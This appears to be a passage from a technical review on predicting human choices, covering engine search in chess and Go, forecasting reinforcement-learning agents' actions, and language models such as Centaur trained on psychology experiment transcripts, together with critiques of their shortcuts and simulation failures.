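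There is more direct evidence that strong players notice these problems. When the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake, players rated above 2800 avoided it 69% of the time and players rated above 3000 avoided it 83% of the time, compared with a baseline of 35%.

Top players might have calculated the refutation or remembered it, because they study with engines. Repeated openings don't explain the result, because Full Matilda's gain above 3000 was still 20.9% after Carlson removed every case where the player had made the same move in the same position in the training data.

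Go offers a better test because, before 2016, its professionals had no superhuman programs to learn from. Carlson repeated the paired experiment using search by the engine KataGo and a network that imitates Go players.

| Go players | Change in NLL from search scores |
|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | 0.1% worse |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 0.04% better |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 1.8% better |
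| Professionals, 2025 | 2.2% better |

Dan grades are the ranks of strong players. The two groups of professionals don't differ significantly, so copying engines is unlikely to be the main explanation in their case.

The comparison with amateurs is weaker. KataGo searched each of 16 candidate moves separately for the professionals but ran only one smaller search per position for the amateurs, which left almost two-thirds of the candidates without any statistics. The amateurs' scores may have been less useful because they were of lower quality. Also, if amateurs calculate only in a few sharp positions, this would hardly affect the average.

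### Reading the gains by rating

Matilda's total gain jumps from 0.6% for players rated 2700 to 2800 to 4.3% for those rated 2800 to 2900. Most positions below 2800 had no engine scores, so the smaller gain there doesn't show that search is useless for predicting those players. Carlson had Stockfish score nearly all positions above 2800, only the rapid games between 2500 and 2800, and nothing below 2500. Rapid games make up about 6% of the data above 2500.

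In the few rapid games between 2700 and 2800, Matilda's gain was 6.8%, compared with 0.4% in blitz. The larger gain may not come from search alone, because Matilda also corrects for Maia-3's lack of training on rapid games. Jacob and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on ordinary players. They tested search at lower ratings and found small gains or none.

The large gains at the highest ratings partly reflect weaknesses in Maia-3. In its training data, all players above 2600 count for no more than a single 100-point band lower down, and the data doesn't distinguish a 2700 player from a 3200 player. In one middlegame position, raising the rating from 2600 to 3200 cut the probability of its top move from 65% to 27%, a change its training data can't justify. A policy network trained on many more elite games might gain less from an engine. The paired experiment doesn't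 rule this out, because both versions adjust the forecasts of the same frozen Maia-3.

The gains also don't show that grandmasters think like Stockfish. Its scores are evidence about which moves are good, but a player may find a good move by calculating two short lines or by recognizing the position. Searching to depth 21 instead of 14 took about 15 times as long and made almost no difference to the forecasts for players rated between 2800 and 3000, though it helped somewhat above 3000. Carlson trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences might change with another random starting point.

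Most positions don't need an engine search. In a further test, Carlson used simple features, such as the spread of Maia-3's probabilities, the player's rating and the time on the clock, to predict where a search would improve the forecast. Using half the computation on the most promising positions kept 82% of the benefit, while choosing positions at random would have kept about half.

### Predicting artificial agents that plan

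Researchers can't observe a person's plan, so these studies can only infer whether the person planned a move. With artificial agents, researchers can read the plan and measure how much it helps predict the agent's actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) did this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Planning helps in Sokoban because a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good.

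Four agents learned to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, trying out actions in a learned model of the puzzle before they move. DRC has no such model, but it solves puzzles better when it gets more steps of internal computation, so it may plan implicitly. IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a forecast as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the network was right 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the sequence of actions that MuZero's search had visited most. Knowing that sequence did not guarantee a correct forecast, because MuZero searches again before every action and can depart from it.

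DRC and IMPALA have no explicit plan, so the predictor received their internal activations instead. These moderately improved its forecasts for both agents. This is weak evidence of a hidden plan, because the activations helped even for IMPALA and may just describe the puzzle in a form that is easier to learn from.

For these two agents, Chung and colleagues got better predictions by running a copy of the trained agent for five steps in a learned model of the puzzle and giving the result to the predictor. These predictions were also more accurate than the ones for MuZero and Thinker, which were based on those agents' plans. The learned model was almost exact, so the copy nearly always did what the real agent went on to do. Running a copy takes little computation for agents that don't search, but a copy of MuZero would have to repeat MuZero's search at every simulated step.

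The researchers then made the learned models worse, for example by shrinking them or by making the puzzle ignore a quarter of the agent's actions. Action forecasts made by running a copy of the agent in simulation generally lost more accuracy than those based on the agent's plans. In a badly simulated state, the copy may do something it would never do in the real puzzle, whereas MuZero acts on its plan even when the model used to make it is wrong.

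## Language models trained on human choices, 2024 to 2026

Each predictor described so far handles one kind of decision. BEAST takes two lotteries as input, and Maia-3 takes a chess position. A language model takes text, so a single model could in principle predict choices in any experiment that researchers can put into words. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model, Centaur.

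### Building Centaur

The team gathered data from 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions, the information the participant saw, and every response in order. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. Many of the experiments are about lotteries, memory, or learning to sort objects into categories. Others are bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs.

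Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reproduce parts of these transcripts. Shortened and reworded, one from the choices13k lotteries looks like this:

> Option E: 75 points (10% chance) or 17 points (90%). Option S: 4 points or 59 points, chances unknown.
>
> You press **S** and get 4 points. E would have paid 17.
>
> You press **S** and get 4 points. E would have paid 17.
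>
> You press **E** and get 17 points. S would have paid 4.
>
> You press …

The model has to predict the next key.

Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained to continue text. Predicting the next key press is the same kind of task as predicting the next word, so Binz and colleagues could continue the training on their transcripts. They trained the model to lower its NLL only on the participants' responses (the letters in bold), so that it would learn to predict those responses and not the instructions or payoffs.

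Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would be expensive, so the team used low-rank adaptation. A language model repeatedly multiplies its input by large grids of numbers, called weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so that an input X produces the output

XW + α · XL₁L₂,

where α sets the strength of the addition. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. Centaur's adapters have a rank of 8, which means that L₁ has 8 columns and L₂ has 8 rows. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, and training changes only these. Across the whole model, the added parameters amount to 0.15% of the original ones. One pass through the data took about five days on a single specialised processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

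### Predicting new participants

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they fitted 14 specialised models to the same training data. These included a version of prospect theory and several models of how people learn from rewards.

| Predictor | Average NLL on new participants |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 |
| Specialised models | 0.56 |
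| Llama before training on human choices | 0.58 |

An NLL of 0.44 is equivalent to giving the actual response a probability of 64% each time, and 0.56 to giving it 57%. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. Llama, trained only on ordinary text, did almost as well on average as the models psychologists had designed for each task.

Centaur's uncertainty also predicted how long people took to respond. People tend to answer more slowly when several responses are about equally likely. Statistical models based on the spread of Centaur's forecasts explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% using the specialised models' forecasts and 75% using Llama's.

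The comparison with the specialised models is uneven, because each of them used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could use a person's earlier choices in the session to adjust its forecasts to that person. On choices13k, Oh and Gobet list an NLL of 0.43 for Centaur and 0.66 for the specialised model, hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin flip. But people in this experiment face the same problem several times in a row, and in the similar experiments behind BEAST, participants repeated their last choice 83% to 87% of the time. If someone repeats their last choice 85% of the time, a forecast that gives that choice an 85% probability has an NLL of 0.42 without using the problem's payoffs or probabilities.

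Binz and colleagues tested how much Centaur's predictions depended on a person's earlier choices in two experiments, choices13k and one about smaller rewards now against larger ones later. With the earlier choices in its input, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, because the usual way of estimating a ceiling ignores what a person has just done. When it had to predict each response in isolation, it only matched the specialised models, at roughly half of the ceiling. Its advantage over those models in these two experiments therefore came from the earlier choices.

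### New stories, new structures and new domains

The team tested Centaur on experiments that weren't in Psych-101, because testing a model on new participants in familiar experiments doesn't show whether it can predict behaviour in an experiment it wasn't trained on.

One test was a version of the two-step task. In the usual story, people choose a spaceship and look for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship tends to fly to a particular planet. A simple learner repeats whichever choice last led to treasure. A planner works out which planet currently has the most treasure and picks the ship most likely to go there. The two differ when a ship lands on its less usual planet and the person finds treasure, because the planner should then switch to the other ship. Psych-101 includes the spaceship story, but the test used a story about magic carpets.

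Another test changed the structure of the task by using a game called Maggie's farm, in which people choose between three options instead of the two in the most similar Psych-101 experiment. The last test used logic questions from a law school admission exam, and the team had excluded all studies of logical reasoning from the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
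| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The specialised model for the two-step task combines planning with simple learning, but Centaur predicted people's choices better than this model did, using a single pass through its network. However, the specialised model plans only one step ahead, and Centaur had already trained on many people solving the same problem under another name.

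The specialised model did very badly on Maggie's farm, probably because its parameters came from the two-option game and didn't carry over. Centaur's training had also included bandit tasks with more than three options, so a three-option game was similar to its training tasks. On the logic questions, training on other experiments improved the forecasts, but it is hard to judge how good they were without a specialised model for comparison.

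The team tried six more kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur usually predicted people's choices significantly better than Llama did. The exception was a task that required a long sequence of decisions, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That test had only about 3,000 responses, which may be too few to detect a modest gain. Still, planning several steps ahead would matter most in this task, and the result gives no clear evidence that training on other people's choices helps there.

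### Lotteries described in words

Language models can also predict decisions described in text, which older models can't take as input. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* tested this on 1,000 pairs of lotteries whose descriptions contain no numbers. In one pair, the first option pays 1 for sure and the second pays 5 with a probability of 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so the second is obviously better. But from the descriptions alone, someone could reasonably choose either, because the first sounds consistent but unlikely to pay much and the second sounds exciting for people who like risk.

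An average of 31 people chose between the options in each pair. The researchers trained several models on 900 pairs and tested them on the other 100.

| Method | MSE |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on the worded lotteries and on numerical ones | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o trained on the worded lotteries | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o trained on the worded lotteries and on BEAST's predictions | 0.0123 |
| Untrained language models acting as participants, with a statistical correction | 0.0170 |
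| Features based on BEAST, extracted from the text by a language model | 0.0395 |

With 31 people per pair, sampling noise alone adds as much as 0.008 to the error, so the best model may have been close to the lowest error possible. BEAST's ideas didn't help here, although they had helped greatly with numerical lotteries. BEAST is built around expected values, and people who read only the words can't calculate them. The extraction step may also have lost much of what BEAST contains.

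The ranking reversed on numerical lotteries. GPT-4o, trained on about 900 no-feedback problems from the choices13k dataset, had an MSE of 0.0104. BEAST-GB, which combines BEAST with machine learning, had an MSE of about 0.009 when trained on the same problems. General-purpose language models had therefore not replaced theory-based predictors on the problems those predictors were designed for.

### Four experts and two products

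A large model that predicts well can also help researchers find a small one. Binz and colleagues showed this using an experiment by Hilbig and Moshagen, in which people chose between two products based on ratings from four experts. The experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, each rated both products 1 (good) or 0 (bad).

The original study covered three strategies. Each can be written as a set of weights, one per expert, and a product's score is the sum of the weights of the experts who gave it a 1. Suppose the first and fourth experts gave product A a 1, and the second, third and fourth gave product B a 1.

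| Strategy | Weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 |

In take-the-best, each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the choice follows the most reliable expert who rates the products differently. Only this strategy favours product A. Each person also has a parameter for how reliably they pick the product with the higher score.

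The team gave the transcripts to a version of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, and asked it to explain the participants' behaviour. One of its answers was a two-step rule in which people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The team turned this rule into a formula, which fitted people's choices better than any of the three original strategies.

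They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes a model for each parameter fitted to the data:

AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) + 2 × (total NLL).

A lower AIC is better. A model with one fitted parameter and a total NLL of 40 has an AIC of 82. A second parameter adds 2 to the AIC, so it is worth including only if it lowers the total NLL by more than 1.

Centaur predicted people's choices better than DeepSeek-R1's rule did (AIC 72.5 versus 181.7), so the rule was missing a lot of regularity in those choices. To find it, the team looked at the ten responses where Centaur's forecasts beat the rule's by the most. Kuperwajs and colleagues had used a network in the same way to find mistakes in their model of four-in-a-row. In the ten responses, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it, as in the example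 with A and B. The rule counts ratings first, so it predicts B.

The team then blended the two steps instead of applying them in a strict order. The blend gives take-the-best a weight of σ and equal weighting a weight of 1 − σ. If σ is 0.9, A scores 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × 2, or about 1.21, and B scores about 1.09, so the formula favours A. It would favour B if σ were below 0.8. With an AIC of 71.7, this formula, which has two parameters per person, matched a model with 70 billion parameters.

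The comparison somewhat favors the formula, because the team fitted its parameters to the same people whose choices they used to score it, while Centaur had never trained on those people. The team had also designed the blend after looking at some of the responses it had to explain. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and the analysis used only the tenth of them that the team had kept for testing. Even so, one small change lowered the AIC by 110 points, much more than the flexibility of an extra parameter would normally produce.

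The formula doesn't establish the team's conclusion that people combine heuristics instead of weighting and adding the ratings, because a blend of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With a σ of 0.9, the blend's weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. Someone who weighted and added the ratings, but trusted the best expert far more than the stated reliabilities justify, would make the same choices.

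Other researchers have automated the search for such formulas. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, a system by Rmus and colleagues (2025) in which a language model reads data from an experiment, writes a model of the participants as code, and revises it based on how well it fits the data. In four areas, including planning and working memory, the resulting models matched or beat both Centaur and the best models researchers had written by hand. However, each formula applies only to the task it was written for.

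### How small the model can be

A model doesn't need 70 billion parameters to cover many tasks. Oh and Gobet trained 14 language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They also created a second test from 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average NLL for the smallest and largest models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Model | New participants | New experiments |
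|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, before training on choices | 0.731 | 1.03 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, after | 0.528 | 0.92 |
| 14 billion parameters, before | 0.647 | 0.87 |
| 14 billion parameters, after | 0.509 | 0.79 |
| Centaur, as Oh and Gobet reproduced it | 0.524 | 0.82 |

Training the smallest model on human choices lowered its NLL on new participants by 0.203. Making the trained model 23 times larger lowered it by another 0.019, about a tenth as much.

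The small models in the table used adapters of rank 16. With larger adapters, which let training change more of the model, the smallest one outperformed the reproduced Centaur. To match it, a model needed 8 billion parameters with rank 4 adapters, 3 billion with rank 8, 1.7 billion with rank 16, and 0.6 billion with rank 32. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters also matched it at rank 64. Training a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about four hours on one processor, compared with five days for Centaur.

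The reproduced Centaur scored slightly worse than the published one, by 0.024 on average across the experiments, perhaps because the software differed. That gap is as large as most of the differences between the trained models. But the median gap was only 0.006, so it is fairly safe to conclude that small models come close to Centaur on familiar experiments.

More participants from the same experiments would probably not help much either. Oh and Gobet trained the 14-billion-parameter model on a sixteenth of the participants, then repeatedly doubled the number. The four doublings brought improvements of 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Every sample included people from all 160 experiments, so the results don't show how many different experiments a model needs.

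Model size matters much more on new experiments than on new participants. In some of the new experiments, people answer on a long scale, which raises the average NLL and exaggerates the differences between models. A fairer measure is how far each model gets from random guessing (0%) to perfect prediction (100%). By that measure, eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters scored 45% to 48% on new participants and 26% to 45% on new experiments. Centaur scored 46% on new experiments, about the same as the largest Qwen model, which is a fifth of Centaur's size but from a newer generation.

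A small model can apparently learn the patterns in 160 experiments, but it has less general knowledge to apply to unfamiliar tasks. Even before any training on choices, the larger models predicted people's choices in new experiments better than the smaller ones did, and they kept most of this lead after training.

The benefit comes specifically from training on data about individual choices. Training language models to follow instructions or to reason did not make them better at predicting the responses in Psych-101. A model called Socrates, trained on 2.9 million responses to social science surveys, did worse than the model it was built from. Learning how groups with certain characteristics tend to answer did not substitute for following one person's choices from trial to trial.

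Training on human choices made most of the small models better at predicting people but worse at mathematics and planning. Six of the eight did significantly worse on a test of school mathematics, and six did worse on a set of formal planning problems, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Larger models tended to lose less at mathematics, and Centaur's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

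### Why assistants predict people less well

Most language models that people use have gone through post-training, in which developers take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it to follow instructions, reason correctly or process images. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions using a new dataset, Psych-201, which has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Psych-201 has about 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101, covers a wider range of experiments, and includes more studies of children and of people outside Western countries.

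The base model predicted human choices better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison, across three families of models and many sizes. The gap, measured as an effect size (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, so post-training made predictions slightly but consistently worse on average. Changing the prompt format didn't remove the gap.

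In the Qwen family, the gap between base models and those trained to follow instructions has grown over time, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so language models are not getting worse at this in general. The trend comes from a single family, and researchers can make the comparison only where a developer releases both the base and instruction-trained versions of a model.

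Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces human habits with correct answers. A base model learns from text that reflects people's heuristics and biases. Developers then reward the model for being right, and it stops predicting the mistakes that people make. This fits the finding that the gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. For the language experiments, the team offers the slightly different explanation that base models are models of human language and any further training pulls them away from it. That could also explain why training on images, which isn't mainly about correct answers, does some harm. The team didn't vary the rewards to test these explanations against each other.

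The team found that post-trained models matched people's responses less often than base models did, so post-training must change which response a model considers most likely, not just make the model more confident. Overconfidence alone would raise the NLL without lowering accuracy, though it may still account for part of the gap in NLL.

Many researchers try to make language models more human-like by telling them whom to imitate. The team tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where these were known. The details made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in studies of development, where behaviour is known to change with age.

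Personal details might still help a model trained to use them, since none of these models had learned, for example, how a 12-year-old's choices in a bandit task differ from an adult's. The transcripts also contain the person's earlier responses, which may already provide much of the same information.

Post-training can also make models better at predicting people. Centaur, which was made by further training a base model, predicted people better than that base model did on Psych-201 experiments it had not trained on, with an effect size of 0.28. This improvement is about twice as large as the decline caused by training models to reason.

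### Reasoning before predicting

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer, did poorly on Psych-201. Developers had trained them to reach correct answers, and people often don't reason carefully, so the poor results may not mean that reasoning itself gets in the way of predicting people. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using reinforcement learning to train large language models to explain human decisions*, instead rewarded a model for reasoning that led to accurate predictions of people.

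Oh and Gobet summarise the method. The researchers started with a post-trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and used 13,102 problems from choices13k for training. For each problem, the model wrote 12 attempts, each with some reasoning followed by a forecast of how many people would choose each option. An attempt earned

1 − |observed choice rate − predicted choice rate|,

plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for using the right format. If 71% of people chose option B, for example, a forecast of 60% earned 0.89 and a forecast of 40% earned 0.69, before the bonus. The training then made the model more likely to write attempts like those that had earned more than the average of the 12. Nobody told the model what good reasoning about people looks like, so it had to find out which kinds of reasoning led to better forecasts.

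The written reasoning improved the predictions, and Zhu and colleagues found that it was a cause of the model's accuracy. Reasoning is therefore not harmful in itself. Its effect seems to depend on whether training rewards a model for finding the best option or the one people choose.

The improvement required more computation. Reinforcement learning took about 80 hours on four processors, while training the model to give forecasts directly took about five hours on one. The model trained with reinforcement learning also has to write out its reasoning for every forecast. Choosing between lotteries doesn't require planning, so the model may use this reasoning only to compare payoffs, estimate how people will react to a rare loss, or recall a known bias. These results don't show whether the reasoning would also help predict choices that depend on a long sequence of moves.

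## What those language models rely on, and where they fail, 2025 to 2026

On the choices13k lotteries, Centaur's advantage over a specialised model came from having access to each person's earlier choices, which people often repeat. Critics suspect that in other experiments, too, it often predicts from earlier choices without using information about the task.

A forecast based on habit is accurate while the habit lasts but goes wrong when the situation changes. If an option stops being rewarding, most people will notice and switch, but a model that relies only on earlier choices will keep predicting the old option.

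### Taking the task away

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested Centaur after removing either the task information or the record of choices. Without the task information, it still predicted people's choices better than specialised cognitive models did. In other tasks, where they removed the record of choices, it did worse than those models. They concluded that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task.

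Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of them, people see trees that differ in leafiness and branchiness and learn which kinds grow well in each of two gardens. They press I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding altered the transcripts in three ways:

- **No instructions:** they deleted the explanation of the task but kept the record of trees, choices and points.
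- **Choices only:** they kept nothing except the sequence of keys.
- **Misleading instructions:** they replaced the explanation with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Liu and Ding argued that if Centaur understood the tasks, its accuracy should fall to about chance without the instructions, and it should always answer J when told to. Neither happened. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. But every alteration made its predictions significantly worse, so it had been using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

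The specialised models are easy to beat on some of these tasks. The table gives the NLLs that Oh and Gobet list for the unaltered transcripts.

| Task | Centaur | Specialised model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting trees in two gardens | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Judgment from several cues | 1.12 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Bandit with related options | 1.83 | 2.76 | 3.40 |

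On the gardening task, the specialised model did worse than random guessing. Centaur could have beaten it by guessing, so beating it is not evidence of a shortcut.

The misleading instructions are also an odd test for a model of people. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict which keys participants pressed, rather than to follow instructions in the text. The altered transcript describes someone who was told to press J every time but often pressed I. A good forecaster would stop relying on the instruction after a few trials.

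Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported the finding as overfitting, but Centaur's original scores came from participants it had not trained on, so memorizing particular people's answers can't explain those scores. Centaur could still have learned response habits common in these experiments.

### Masking what people saw

Oh and Gobet tested the objection on more experiments and removed information in smaller steps. They divided each transcript into the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback, and the participants' earlier choices. They then tested eight of their small models on 27 experiments.

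Their new step was to mask the content of the stimuli and feedback while keeping the format. "You see a small white triangle" might become "You see a shape", and a payoff might become "some points". They also cut the instructions to a list of the possible responses. If a model only finds the place where a choice belongs and continues the pattern of earlier choices, masking should hardly affect it.

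They measured the effect of each step as the share of information retained:

R = (ln *k* − NLL after removal) / (ln *k* − NLL with the full transcript).

*k* is the number of possible responses, and ln *k* is the NLL of random guessing. R is 1 if the removal does no harm and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. On the choices13k lotteries, where *k* is 2 and ln *k* is 0.693, their smallest model has an NLL of 0.44 with the full transcript. If removing the instructions raised this to 0.48, R would be 0.213/0.253, or 0.84. If masking raised it to 0.723, R would be −0.030/0.253, or −0.12.

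Those two values of R match the averages that Oh and Gobet found across all the experiments:

| What the model received | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Transcript without instructions | 0.84 |
| Transcript with stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices and a list of possible responses | −0.26 |

The averages fell in this order for all eight models. Masking the content accounted for 75.7% of the total loss, and removing the instructions for 12.5%. In 18 of the 27 experiments, predictions got worse at every step. Of the nine exceptions, five only swapped the order of two conditions that were already at or below chance, and four were genuine reversals.

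These models therefore don't predict from choice history alone. But the results don't show how well a model designed to use a person's history could predict from it. A negative R means the model would have done better by guessing, so the altered transcripts must have misled it. The models had not trained on transcripts full of placeholders, and that unfamiliar wording may explain some of the drop in score. A model trained only on sequences of choices might score well above zero.

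The average also hides differences between tasks. Oh and Gobet confirmed that choice history alone gives accurate predictions on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined. They tested small models related to Centaur, which predict about as well as Centaur on familiar experiments but may not rely on exactly the same information.

### Shuffling the trials

Oh and Gobet also checked whether their models respond to the order of earlier trials only when the order matters. In one experiment, 768 people saw sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. Each set was drawn independently, so shuffling the earlier trials should not change the forecast for the next one. In the other, 1,295 people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so shuffling those trials produces a sequence the experiment could never have generated.

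For each forecast, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. The probabilities hardly varied in the odd-one-out experiment, which is evidence against a model that mainly repeats the latest response. They did vary in the experiment on delayed rewards. This is consistent with that experiment's design, but a model that relied on repetition would also be sensitive to order. Only the odd-one-out result is therefore evidence against repetition, and a model that ignored the earlier trials altogether would also have given stable predictions there.

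### What remains of the objection

The instructions matter surprisingly little, as Liu and Ding had found. One harmless explanation is that the rest of the transcript makes them redundant. In the gardening task, the feedback after a rejected tree shows how many points the person would have earned by planting it. A few such trials are enough for a reader to work out what the two keys do and what the goal is.

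This leaves open how the models would handle instructions that change the task but not the transcript's format, such as telling people to collect as few points as possible. Liu and Ding's misleading order doesn't settle this, because the people whose choices were being predicted never received it. A fairer test would give real participants new instructions and check whether the model's forecasts change with their behaviour, especially in the first few trials, before their choices reveal the new goal.

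### Predicting one choice and generating a session

All of these tests measure how well a model predicts the next choice from a person's real history. Running the model as a simulated participant is harder. The model receives the instructions, makes a choice, gets feedback on it, and continues from its own history until the session ends.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a reversal task. People choose repeatedly between two options, one of which pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the probabilities swap. Suppose someone chooses option 1 for the first 55 trials and option 2 for the other 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. But if the model generates the choices itself, it never switches.

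Small errors can also build up. Suppose that after the swap, a person has a 30% chance of switching on each trial, but a model puts it at 5%. When the model predicts a real person's choices, this error affects only the few trials before the person switches, because the transcript then includes the new choice and the model can follow it. When the model simulates a participant on its own, the error affects every trial until the model switches. After ten trials, 97% of people would have switched, but only 40% of simulated participants would have.

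Each repeated choice in the simulated transcript makes the participant look more like someone who never switches, so a model that has learned from people's habits may lower the probability of a switch even further. Centaur's training used only real histories, so the model was never trained to recover from its own mistakes.

### What Centaur does on its own

Binz and colleagues did run Centaur this way. One test was the horizon task, in which people choose between two options with unknown average rewards. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and people then make either one or six free choices. Suppose the left option has averaged 50 points over three tries and the right option gave 45 on its only try. With one choice left, it makes sense to take the left. With six left, trying the right again may lose 5 points, but if its average turns out to be 55, taking it on the five remaining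 choices gains 5 points each time. People explore more when they have more choices left, which psychologists call the horizon effect.

Centaur averaged 54.12 points in its simulated sessions, and people averaged 52.78. Binz and colleagues found the two averages equivalent within a margin of 3 points. They also report that Centaur sought out the less familiar option about as much as people did.

The other main test of Centaur was the two-step task, which separates habit from planning. Suppose ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and otherwise to the blue one, and ship B does the opposite. If the chance of treasure is 30% on red and 60% on blue, a planner values ship A at 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.39 and ship B at 0.51. A learner driven by habit skips this calculation. Like people's sessions, some of Centaur's simulated sessions looked like pure habit, some like pure planning, and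 some like a mixture.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on three tasks and found that its simulated behaviour differed from the behaviour it was supposed to match:

| Task | Predicting the next choice | Running on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal task | Better than Llama | Weak reversals, and none at all in some runs |
| Horizon task | About as good as the specialised model | No horizon effect, and too little improvement over the free choices |
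| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Worse than the specialised model | Too many errors |

In the reversal task, Centaur was compared with a simple simulated learner rather than with people. After each choice, the learner moves its estimate of that option's value halfway towards the latest payoff. If the estimate is 0.8 and the option pays nothing three times in a row, the estimate falls to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1, so the learner soon begins to favour the alternative. Some of Centaur's runs kept choosing the option that no longer paid, while others switched between the two almost at random.

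Llama reversed more like the learner than Centaur did, but it predicted the learner's next choice less accurately. The researchers used the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, whereas Binz and colleagues built Centaur from the base version, so the comparison can't show that training on human choices caused Centaur's failure to reverse.

The horizon results conflict more directly, since both teams used the same kind of task. They may differ partly because the teams measured different things. A player who picks the better option 60% of the time at first and 80% at the end can have the same average as one who picks it 70% of the time throughout, but only the first player improves. A model that matches people's average score, as Centaur did, therefore may not match how their choices change from trial to trial. The teams' findings on exploration are harder to reconcile.

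Centaur was not trained on the card sorting test, in which people match each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. A card with one blue cross could go with one red triangle by number, three yellow crosses by shape, or four blue balls by colour. People have to discover the current rule from feedback, and it changes without warning. Centaur stuck to old rules after negative feedback much more often than people did, and it also abandoned correct rules too often.

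These failures matter most when researchers try out experiments on simulated participants before recruiting real ones, a use that Binz and colleagues propose. A simulation without a horizon effect would mislead a researcher about the likely results of an experiment on exploration. A system that forecasts one action at a time from a person's real record avoids much of the problem, because each new observation corrects its input.

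### Behaviour without cognition

Some critics object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind even where it predicts well. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, as the established theories ACT-R and Soar do for memory, learning and other processes. Centaur proposes none, so they call it a step towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition".

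They also think Centaur's method is too flexible. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but a language model could learn to predict data in which they did. Binz and colleagues had tried to show that Centaur is specific to people. In a test based on economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's responses with only 35%. This suggests that the trained model fits people better than it fits other agents, but it doesn't answer Orr's objection that the same training would have worked on other data.

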